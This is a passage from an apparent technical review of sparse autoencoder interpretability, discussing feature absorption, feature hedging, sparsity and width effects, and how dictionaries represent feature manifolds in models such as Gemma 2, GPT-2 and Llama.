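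A weaker form of absorption appeared in another test, where 5% of the child feature's occurrences came without the parent. Full absorption would cause errors on those inputs, because the child latent would add some of the parent's direction to the reconstruction when the parent was absent. The SAE learned partial absorption instead, with the parent latent firing at 0.67 when both features were present.

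Absorption doesn't depend on the L1 penalty. A BatchTopK SAE trained on a larger set of 12 features also showed absorption. This SAE has a fixed budget of active latents, so representing a parent and child with one latent frees another to reconstruct something else.

### The word "short" in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues ran a test in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words, where the right answer is known for every case. Their prompts listed words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the new word's first letter from the activation vectors at that word. For each letter, they then found the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

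No SAE matched the probe's accuracy. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

In an SAE trained on the layer 3 residual stream, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a good detector of words that start with S (its F1 score is 0.81). But it doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

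The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction for S, about a fifth of that for the main S latent, 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds roughly the same amount of the S direction.

The researchers checked whether the model uses this contribution by setting latents to zero one at a time and measuring how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085, the "short" latent, had an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, its effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore relying on the small part of this latent that represents the first letter.

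Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate these latents would probably label one "starts with S" and the other "short". Both labels are reasonable, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the first latent misses "short" or that the second helps the model spell it. Chanin and colleagues point out that this matters most for people who want a latent to track every case of a behaviour such as deception.

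### Harmless and harmful splits

Some splits leave the broad feature easy to recover. In a layer 0 SAE of the same width, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for words that start with L, one for lower case and one for upper case. A researcher can use either latent alone or combine them to detect words starting with L in either case. Chanin and colleagues therefore regard this kind of splitting as not necessarily a problem.

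With absorption, a broad latent's label doesn't indicate which cases the latent will miss. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that might fire on 95% of words starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%. Listing those exceptions could require examining many word-specific latents.

To tell harmless splits from absorption, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They count a latent as part of a harmless split if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Absorption produces no such jump, because each absorbing latent covers only a few words. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. For N, every added latent contributed less than 0.01.

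However, the boundary between the two depends partly on word frequency. A latent for a very common word starting with S could raise F1 enough to count as part of a split, even though it would leave the same kind of gap as the "short" latent.

"Absorption" also has another meaning in recent work. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses it for the collapse of a parent and its children, such as fruit and {apple, banana, pear}, into one shared direction. This is closer to the merging in the 2023 conjecture. With an L0 penalty, the shared direction is cheaper than separate child latents when

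λ > α²k / (k − 1)

where k is the number of active children and α measures what the shared direction leaves out of each. We can recover the formula by supposing that separate latents incur k penalties, while the shared latent incurs one penalty and an error of α² per child. Under this accounting, a strong penalty favours a coarse summary, provided that the children differ little. In the other kind of absorption, the parent and child keep separate latents and the reconstruction can be perfect.

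### Absorption by width and sparsity

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latents for a letter, including any harmless splits. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires, and estimate how much each active latent affects the model's answer. A word counts as absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe direction above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of these words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

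In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the absorption rate was higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active. The rate varied widely between letters but had no obvious pattern by layer. The researchers found some absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including those in the smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

Broad latents lose more of their cases in wider dictionaries because these have room for more word-specific latents, each of which can take over some of those cases. Training for sparsity further encourages this. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also infers from SAEBench results that low L0 leads to high absorption.

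These rates probably underestimate absorption, because the metric misses cases in which several latents share the parent's direction or the main latent still fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17. By then the model has moved the first-letter information from the word to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the word has little effect. Karvonen and colleagues adapted the metric to cover all layers, partial absorption and multiple absorbing latents. In their comparison of seven SAE designs, Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores.

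An editing experiment suggests that absorption makes latents less reliable for changing a model's output. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma predicted by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another letter. This worked better in the SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000. The edit changed the prediction completely for some words and not at all for others, as we would expect if an absorbing latent supplies the first letter for some of them.

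Absorption may also help explain why the score for words beginning with "a" fell as Peng and colleagues widened their dictionaries, but it doesn't explain why the score recovered at the largest widths. Narrow dictionaries are prone to a different fault, feature hedging, in which one latent mixes correlated features, so they aren't necessarily more faithful.

### Gaps that matching can miss

Absorption is easy to overlook when comparing dictionaries of different widths. Suppose a narrow SAE has a "starts with S" latent that fires on every word starting with S, and a wide SAE has one that doesn't fire on "short". In the toy model, the parent latent kept exactly the right direction, so the two latents could have a cosine similarity of 1.

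A complete latent and one that misses some of its cases can score 1 under the masked cosine similarity of Bricken and colleagues, because the two may have identical activations on the tokens where the incomplete one fires. Even without masking, a latent that has lost 5% of its squared activation has a similarity of √0.95, or about 0.97, with the complete one. A broad latent that seems to persist in a wider dictionary, like the periodicity latent in the astronomy dictionaries, may therefore have stopped firing on some of its former cases.

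Looking for hierarchies within one dictionary has the opposite problem. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tree SAE* that existing methods assume a child latent fires only when its parent does. After full absorption, the two latents never fire together, so these methods would miss the pair even if the features are related in the model.

### Why an optimal dictionary cannot keep both

The toy model and the "short" example show absorption in particular cases. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows more generally that, at an optimum of the L1 objective, no latent can fire only while another is active, unless the two have the same direction. This result applies to an idealised SAE whose activations are optimised for each input instead of computed by a simple encoder.

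For two latents a and b that are sometimes both off, the condition is

1 − cos(a, b) ≤ (largest activation of b while a is off) / (mean activation of b)

where cos(a, b) is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and the mean is over all inputs. The same must hold with a and b exchanged.

Let a be a latent for dogs and b a latent for labradors. If b never fires while a is off, the right-hand side is zero. The condition then holds only if the cosine similarity is 1, which means the two latents add the same direction. A separate parent and child are therefore unstable, however different their directions are.

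Suppose b is independent of a and fires with strength 1 on 5% of inputs. Its mean activation is 0.05, so the right-hand side is 20. The left-hand side is at most 2, so the condition holds for any pair of directions.

As in the toy model, the SAE can move a little of the dog direction into the labrador latent and lower the dog latent's activation on labradors to compensate. Only inputs with a labrador but no dog would prevent this, because the dog latent would need a negative activation to cancel the extra dog direction, and activations cannot be negative. In a strict hierarchy no such inputs exist, so nothing stops the SAE from continuing until the dog latent no longer fires on labradors.

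Dorrell states the full condition in terms of a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a set of points. Each input on which latent a is off becomes a point, with one coordinate for the activation of each latent. The coordinates are scaled so that −1 means off and 0 means average. For the dictionary to be stable, the list of negated cosine similarities between a and all the latents must lie inside the hull of these points. With only one other latent, the hull is an interval. This interval is usually wide for independent features, but for a parent a and its child b it is the single point −1, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1.

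Mutually exclusive categories satisfy the condition much more easily, so an SAE can handle a hierarchy in two ways. It can split "dog" into a latent for each breed, or use one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one category contains everything the others don't cover.

This also suggests that the broad latent should cover fewer cases as the dictionary grows. Once labradors, poodles and greyhounds have their own latents, the original dog latent covers only the remaining breeds. If every breed had its own latent, the original would have nothing left to cover. The upper- and lower-case L latents and the incomplete S latent could be different stages of this process, which Dorrell argues has no natural end until the dictionary is extremely wide.

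### Testing the condition in GPT-2

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated it. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, and none of those violated it either.

The condition can fail on data unlike the SAE's training text. One latent usually responded to foreign words inside English text. On French Wikipedia, it fired so widely that it was active whenever a grammar latent was, which made it a strict parent. On English text, that kind of grammar latent fired almost only when the foreign-word latent was off. A hierarchy between two latents can therefore depend on the text as well as on what the latents represent. The condition also failed when the SAE was applied to other layers, with 22 violations at layer 6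 and 146 at layer 4.

The test can be easy to pass. If a latent's mean activation is 0.01, it passes if it fires just once at strength 0.02 while the other latent is off, whatever their directions. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. In the toy model where 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the latents satisfy the pairwise condition despite partial absorption. The GPT-2 result fits the theory, but it doesn't show how many of the latents have absorbed a parent.

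### When the parent is missing

If the training objective removes a latent that fires on all of a parent feature's cases, even when the data contain that feature, then the absence of such a latent from a wide SAE is no evidence that the model lacks the feature. In the toy model, the parent feature was present by construction, and the SAE still did not learn such a latent.

Absorption doesn't establish that the model has the parent feature either. The inputs p and p + c could come from a parent and a child, or from two mutually exclusive features whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If feature strengths never vary, both cases produce the same activation vectors, so training an SAE on them can't determine which description is right. The second description resembles the clusters in the 2023 conjecture.

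The evidence that Gemma has a general first-letter feature comes mainly from a probe rather than from the SAE's dictionary. A single probe direction identifies words that start with S, including ones that the main S latent misses, and removing that direction from the "short" latent nearly eliminates that latent's effect on spelling. Similar tests could show whether a model has a general base64 feature even when a wide SAE has many specific base64 latents in place of the broad one.

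## How faithful is a narrow dictionary's summary?

Training a narrower SAE reduces absorption, which leaves fewer gaps in the broad latents, but it worsens another fault. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this fault feature hedging. When an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, and the features are correlated, its latents pick up pieces of features that have no latent of their own. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty.

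### How a latent picks up a second feature

Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a latent fires with strength 1 whenever A is present. B accompanies A 30% of the time and never occurs alone, and the SAE has no latent for it. If the latent's decoder direction is A + βB, the average squared error on inputs with A is

0.7β² + 0.3(1 − β)² = 0.30 − 0.6β + β²

The error is 0.30 with the pure direction A and falls to a minimum of 0.21 at β = 0.3. Adding a small amount of B always helps, because it lowers the error in proportion to β and raises it only in proportion to β². The mixed direction has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with A, so comparing directions would hardly reveal the difference. If the encoder also responds to B, so that the latent fires more strongly when both features are present, the best mixture contains more B (0.37) and the error falls to 0.19.

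B may also occur without A. The SAE's decoder bias, which is part of every reconstruction, can then supply B's average contribution. For a latent that fires with strength 1 exactly when A is present, the best choices are

latent direction = A + [P(B given A) − P(B without A)] B

bias = P(B without A) B

Only the correlation between the features ends up in the latent. This agrees with the experiments of Chanin and colleagues, who trained SAEs with one latent on artificial data containing two features:

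| Relation of B to A | P(B given A) | P(B without A) | B in the latent, by the formula | B in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only occurs with A | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Positive, about a quarter of the A component |
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None; the bias contains 0.2 B |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive if the L1 penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

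In the first case, the trained SAE mixed B into its encoder and decoder about equally. Allowing for a responsive encoder raises the predicted B component from 0.20 to 0.24, close to the quarter the researchers observed.

A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing only for the positively correlated features. In that case, a latent that contains some B also fires on inputs with B alone, which increases the penalty. If B never occurs alone, the mixture causes no extra firing, and neither does a negative component.

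With a second latent and the same weak penalty, the SAE recovered both correlated features perfectly. For features in a strict parent-child relationship, however, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

### When is the mixture a fair summary?

If the features mixed into a latent are its own subtypes, hedging produces the kind of summary that Bricken and colleagues described. Suppose a model represents a dog as an "animal" direction plus a perpendicular "dog" direction, and does the same for cats and horses. If 60% of animals in the text are dogs, 30% are cats and 10% are horses, the best direction for a single animal latent is

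animal + 0.6 dog + 0.3 cat + 0.1 horse

This is the average activation vector for an animal, and the earlier calculation for a merged cluster also gave the mean. The summary is closer to the vectors for common animals. Its cosine similarity is 0.94 with the vector for a dog but only 0.64 with the vector for a horse.

If B merely tends to appear in the same texts as A, the same arithmetic contaminates the latent with B. A researcher who turned up the latent to add A to the model's activity would also add B. The latent could also fire on text that contains B but not A. With an encoder direction of A + 0.3B and no firing threshold, B alone at a strength of about 3.3 would activate the latent as strongly as A alone at strength 1.

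The reconstruction error is the same in both situations, so the loss does not favour fair summaries over contaminated ones. Besides its assumption about geometry, the 2023 account therefore requires an assumption about the data, namely that the features a narrow latent mixes belong together.

### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues had to measure hedging indirectly in language models. They reasoned that if an old latent contains part of a missing feature, that part should leave it once the feature gets its own latent. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it, and compared it with a copy trained further on the same text without the new latents. The hedging degree is how much the old latents' decoder directions differ between the two SAEs, measured along the new latents' directions, minus the same quantity for 64 random directions. They used decoder directions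 because absorption should change only the parent latent's encoder.

Across Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it never reached zero at any width. BatchTopK SAEs showed more hedging than L1 SAEs, possibly because the L1 penalty discourages some positive mixing.

Part of the decline in hedging degree with width may come from how it is measured. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. If each new latent affected the same number of old ones, the average change per old latent would fall as the dictionary grew, even if hedging remained common. The hedging degree measures the influence of only the next 64 features, whereas a real dictionary may be missing millions. The paper is a preprint that Shi and colleagues list as not peer reviewed.

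The measure doesn't separate summaries from contamination either. In a case study, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE of width 8,192, and it learned to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets. Since "rel" can link other things too, the old latent seems to have been a "rel" latent biased towards the attribute's most common use. That is hedging by the paper's definition, but it is also a reasonable coarse summary.

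A narrow dictionary's errors are easier to measure on artificial data, where the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated activation vectors from 16,384 features and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on those vectors. The best design averaged an F1 score of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect its closest feature. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, so the activation vectors contained enough information to do better. Strengthening the correlations between features raised the variance the SAEs explained but slightly lowered their F1 scores, as expected from hedging. The data also contain hierarchies and overlapping directions, so hedging may not explain the whole gap.

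### Too few active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents can fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two are present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When an SAE started at the correct solution but had its L0 set to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution. If the first feature was correlated with the other four, their latents each gained a component of it, with the same sign as the correlation. Without correlation, there was no mixing.

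Negative components are particularly odd. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" just because the two rarely occur together.

The mixed latents mentioned earlier came from a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE reconstructed the data better than a dictionary of the correct features did, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Every latent in the trained SAE was mixed, whereas at an L0 of 18 many were still correct.

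The paper's proof resembles the calculation for A and B. Suppose two features are present with strengths m₁ and m₂, but only the first one's latent can fire. Tilting that latent by a small amount ε towards the second feature reduces the error on this input by about 2εm₁m₂, while the added error on other inputs grows only with ε². For small enough ε the total error falls, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum.

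However, the proof assumes an SAE without biases, and it predicts positive mixing between any two features that sometimes compete in this way, even if they are negatively correlated. The experiments found negative mixing between negatively correlated features. A decoder bias could explain the difference, since it can supply a feature's average contribution and leave only the correlation for the latents to capture.

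The best L0 also depends on width. When the researchers trained SAEs with 25 latents on the data with 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present on average. Even then, the latents mixed in some of the other 25 features. A narrow dictionary should therefore have a lower L0 than a wide one, and comparing widths at a fixed L0 may disadvantage one of them.

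*Sparse but Wrong* trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. On a benchmark of more than 100 detection tasks, classifiers that used a few latents worked best at an L0 of around 200. Most public SAEs it checked had an L0 below 100. The Gemma SAE whose "starts with S" latent missed "short", for example, had an L0 of 59, though it came from a different layer. These results suggest that some faults blamed on width may partly come from a low L0, although detection scores are only indirect evidence about the correct features.

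By contrast, the hedging degree changed little with L0. The two results may be compatible, because the hedging degree is meant to detect features that had no latent before, while a low L0 can also mix features that already have one.

### The price of separate latents

An SAE may also learn a coarse description when it has enough latents for a finer one, because several active latents incur a larger sparsity penalty than one. By the formula given earlier from the *HiPACE* preprint, one shared latent gives a lower loss than k separate child latents when the L0 penalty λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). Zhang derives this for a simple family of features in which each child has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is shared by the family and rᵢ is specific to the child. The vectors v and rᵢ are all perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so α measures how much the children differ. When k children are active,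 the activation vector is kv plus α times the sum of their specific directions.

Separate child latents reconstruct this vector exactly, with a total loss of λk. One shared latent reconstructs kv but misses k perpendicular components, each with a squared length of α², so its total loss is λ + α²k.

If three children are active and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. At λ = 0.4, the loss is 1.15 with the shared latent and 1.20 with the separate ones. The shared latent keeps about 92% of the vector's squared length but does not show which three children were active. Zhang calls this collapse "absorption".

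The threshold applies only when at least two children are active together. With one active child, both options use one latent, and the shared latent has the larger error, so it never gives a lower loss. This limits how much the result can explain about the 2023 conjecture, whose best examples of splitting involve alternatives, such as different days of the week. An SAE merges those because it has too few latents, not because separate latents would increase the loss per input.

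The comparison also leaves out Till's combined latents. In this model every active child has strength 1, so a dictionary with one latent for each combination of children could reconstruct any input exactly with a penalty of λ. Its loss would be lower than that of either option in the theorem, but the dictionary would have to be very wide.

### The threshold outside synthetic data

The formula predicted the changeover within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang tested, with a median error of 2.6%. But this check calculated the loss for the same two options on random samples, so it mainly confirmed that the most common number of active children can stand in for the whole distribution. In a harder test that trained actual TopK SAEs, the changeover came within one active latent of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. The other four had families of 16 children, and there the SAEs kept a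 parent latent alongside latents for the children's specific directions.

The first test on a real model failed. Zhang had preregistered the prediction that, across 50 noun families in Pythia-160m, those with higher thresholds would collapse less into a shared latent. Success required a correlation of −0.6 or below, but the result was +0.41. A similar test on the larger Pythia-410m gave +0.49. The preprint attributes much of the problem to family size, which affects how often one latent will win by chance. The test also didn't match the theorem's conditions, because each input contained a single child and the theorem sets no threshold for that case.

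Zhang then developed a different measure, the gap between how closely the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction and how closely they match its individual children. On new families, this gap correlated with the predicted threshold at −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11, after controlling for family size. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these correlations. However, the two layers used different definitions of the shared direction, and the layer 6 definition did no better than random families at layer 11. The results support the predicted ordering of families, but they don't test the threshold's numerical value, because the SAEs were TopK models, which have no λ to compare with the formula.

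The preprint argues that hedging cannot explain its results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents it checked had a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But in Chanin and colleagues' experiments, hedging changed both directions in the same way, so we would expect a hedged latent to have a high similarity. The shared directions in Pythia could therefore come from a shortage of latents as well as from the penalty on active ones.

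## Does widening the dictionary ever stop producing new features?

Hedging and some other faults of narrow dictionaries come from a shortage of latents. According to the convergence claim, a dictionary that keeps widening would eventually have enough latents and settle on one set of true features. Researchers can work out what an SAE with unlimited latents should do, but the answer depends on their assumptions about the features and about how the training objective treats sparsity.

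### Features that can be counted

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, begin with the simplest case, in which each feature has one direction and is either absent or present with strength 1. When a feature occurs, it adds a squared error of 1 to the loss if the SAE has no latent for it, and only the sparsity penalty λ if the SAE does. If feature i occurs on a share pᵢ of inputs, giving it a latent therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so an SAE with N latents does best by covering the N most frequent features.

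In this model, each added latent captures the next most frequent feature, which fits the frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), where α is a positive constant, the total loss with N latents falls as N^−α. Real SAEs show such smooth power laws. If the network had ten million features, widening the dictionary would stop producing new ones at ten million latents.

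That ending depends on each latent responding to only one feature, which Michaud and colleagues assume for convenience. They note that absorption violates this assumption. Till's combined latents violate it too, so the dictionary could keep growing after every feature had a latent.

### Tiling a circle

There is no obvious number of latents for representing a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1. Four latents are enough to reconstruct every point, two for each axis, because a latent can add its direction but not subtract it. But when the SAEs had 8 or 24 latents, the latents' directions spread around the circle and each latent fired only on its own arc, which is called tiling. The loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until the circle had dozens of them.

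A short calculation shows where the saving comes from. Suppose N latents point in evenly spaced directions, and the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest ones. The average L1 is then

tan(π/N) / (π/N)

which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. It can never fall below 1, the length of the vector. The reconstruction is perfect in all three cases, so the extra latents only reduce the penalty.

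Adding latents to tile the circle soon lowers the loss very little. With λ = 0.1, going from 8 latents to 24 lowers it by about 0.0003 per added latent each time the circle feature occurs. A latent for a new discrete feature lowers it by 0.9 each time that feature occurs. The SAE should therefore use its next latent for the new feature unless that feature is about 3,000 times rarer than the circle. Some concepts in text are rarer than others by much more than that, so in a wide enough SAE, using another latent to tile the circle would lower the loss more than using it for the next new feature.

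### How an SAE divides its latents among features

Michaud and colleagues turn this trade-off into a general model, adapted from Ari Brill's work on how neural networks allocate capacity. They assume the features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so the total loss is a sum with one term per feature. Frequencies again fall as i^−(1+α). The loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β, so when β is small, many latents can be added to a feature before further ones stop helping.

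At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another cannot reduce the loss. The marginal saving, which is proportional to pᵢ nᵢ^−(1+β), must therefore be the same for every feature. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α) / (1 + β)

If α is below β, then γ is below 1. As the dictionary grows, the share of latents that goes to any fixed group of common features shrinks towards zero, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is below α, the common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes. The rarest feature found has about one latent, and the number of features found grows only as

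N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the exponent is 1.25/1.5, or about 0.83. Ten times the width gives about 6.8 times as many features, and a thousand times the width about 316 times as many. In the limit, the most common feature would take about 18% of all the latents, and the ten most common would take 44%.

In this model, widening the dictionary keeps producing new features as long as there are more to find, but they make up a shrinking share of the dictionary. The loss curve would not show this, because it follows a power law in both regimes, with exponent α in the first and β in the second.

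One manifold is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which only the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were discrete, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The remaining 97 million latents all went to the one manifold. (A β of about 0.1 reproduces these figures.)

### Are real SAEs in the bad regime?

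The paper leaves this question open, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. It tries to estimate α from how often the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, frequency fell with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which the paper interprets as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in its own formula the exponent is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, at about −0.43 and −0.26. Frequencies can't fall that slowly forever, since the average number of active features would then be infinite, so the measurement is weak evidence about α among rare features. A more speculative estimate in the paper uses exponents from the scaling laws of language models, which would put α between 0.07 and 0.34.

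The estimates of β came from artificial shapes. For the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, and β was only about 0.05, which is below even the lowest positive estimate of α.

However, when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving once the SAE had about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The authors consider this setting more realistic because features in real models vary in intensity. They call the result probably the strongest argument against the idea that manifolds harm SAE scaling.

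The encoder is a likely reason for the early stop. To tile a circle, each latent must fire only on a narrow arc. But a latent fires when the input's component along its direction exceeds a threshold, so the width of the arc depends on the input's radius. A latent that fires within 15 degrees of its direction at radius 1 fires within about 61 degrees at radius 2, and never fires at radius 0.5. If so, the limit comes from the simple encoder rather than the sparsity penalty, and an SAE with a more flexible encoder might go on tiling.

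Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in real SAEs. Latents that tile a simple shape densely should have close neighbours, but few latents did in SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97 in cosine similarity, but in the one SAE the researchers examined, these neighbours were all dead. Many of the surviving latents fired on single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold during training and then stopped. An SAE for Inception-v1, an image classifier, had many more close neighbours, though some could be duplicates.

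The Gemma result is good evidence against dense tiling of circles, because as few as 24 latents spaced evenly around a circle already have a cosine similarity of 0.966 with their nearest neighbours. It is weaker evidence against coarser tiling, or against tiling of higher-dimensional shapes, where thousands of latents can all be less similar to each other than that.

### Years and weekdays in Llama

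In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) first located manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sentences that differed only in a day, temperature, age or colour, and found that the activation vectors at layer 19 formed smooth curves and surfaces. The model seems to use these shapes, because when the researchers gradually moved an activation vector from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers also changed gradually.

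The paper distinguishes two ways for an SAE to represent such a shape. In subspace capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the whole manifold, and their activations give the position on it. In tiling, different latents cover different regions. Tiling can be clean, with hardly any overlap between these latents, or it can be diluted (called "dilution"), with many partly redundant latents that overlap.

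The first test used TopK SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four latents could fire at once. They broke the manifolds into pieces when fewer could fire and diluted them when more could.

They then trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they picked the most useful latents one by one and measured how well the chosen group reconstructed it. The reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so these SAEs were diluting the manifolds. On the manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. On the weekday manifold, latents specialised in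 individual days.

These SAEs therefore use more latents per manifold than the artificial shapes with varying radius suggest. But the paper compares only two dictionary sizes, one twice the other, and reports averages over manifolds and designs, so it doesn't show that the number of latents per manifold keeps growing with width. For some manifolds it probably can't grow for long. There are only seven days of the week, so once each day has a latent, further splitting has to depend on something else, such as context.

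Bhalla and colleagues also give a reason to distrust searches for close neighbours. When they tried to group latents by manifold, they could not separate weekdays, colours and temperatures using the cosine similarity of decoder directions. Measuring which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, worked much better. Gemma's dictionaries could therefore contain tiled manifolds that Michaud and colleagues did not detect.

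If a manifold is one feature, the number of latents doesn't tell us the number of features. The paper argues that interpretability should treat the whole manifold as the unit, and proposes a method for grouping latents accordingly. The method recovered the known temperature and colour manifolds, and an unfamiliar one for the degree of measurement error in scientific writing. The paper regards this grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once make the groups unreliable.

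### How much does extra width help at each layer?

The shape of the set of activation vectors may also explain why some layers benefit more from a wider dictionary. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. It estimated how quickly reconstruction error falls with width at each layer, and compared this with the geometry of that layer's activation vectors. It described the geometry mainly by intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways to move within the set of vectors near a given point) and curvature (how sharply the set bends away from a flat surface).

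Extra width helped less at layers with more curvature. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how much the extra width helped. Since geometry changes with depth, the researchers checked whether a layer's position could explain the pattern instead. They left out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted the results for those layers from the rest. Each measure of geometry gave better predictions than any formula based on depth.

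In real layers, dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so the researchers also built 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. On these manifolds, intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell with width, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width, 4,096 latents. SAEs reconstructed the flat manifolds almost perfectly.

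This is roughly what we would expect if SAEs approximate curved shapes with many small flat pieces. But a layer with many ordinary one-directional features active at once would also have a high intrinsic dimension, so the correlation does not prove that the features are manifolds. SAEs of different widths also received different amounts of training. Finally, the study measures error rather than features, and an error curve can flatten either because the SAE is using its latents for tiling or because the remaining features are extremely rare.

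The "wall" in the title is error that would remain no matter how many latents were added. Zaher and colleagues could estimate this error at only six layers, where SAEs of at least three widths were available, and they leave open whether it would persist at unlimited width. An ideal dictionary should have no such wall, because with enough latents it could have a direction as close as necessary to every point of a curved shape.

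### One latent for every ray

Dorrell works out what such an ideal dictionary would contain, without assuming anything about the model's features. Suppose an SAE reconstructs an activation vector from two latents with different directions. As with Till's combined latents, a single latent pointing in the direction of the reconstruction would produce the same vector with a lower L1. If there is no limit on the number of latents, the SAE should add that one. The same argument applies to every vector, so at the optimum each vector activates at most one latent. A dictionary with a separate latent for every activation vector in the training data is one such optimum.

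The optimum often needs fewer latents than that. A latent can fire at any strength, so it can represent every vector that lies in the same direction from the decoder bias. The narrowest optimal dictionary has one latent for each of these directions. Vectors very close to the bias need no latent, because representing them would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error.

Splitting therefore stops if the data lie on a small number of rays. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points that formed a cross in two dimensions, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. Points along a single line need at most two latents.

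A language model's activation vectors are unlikely to lie on just one ray per feature, even if all its features are discrete. Suppose a model had 100 features, each either on or off, and exactly five were on for each input. There would be about 75 million possible combinations, each normally on its own ray, so a dictionary of unlimited size would contain 75 million latents instead of 100. If the features also varied in strength, every new mixture of strengths would add another ray. The number of latents would then be limited only by the number of training vectors. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion.

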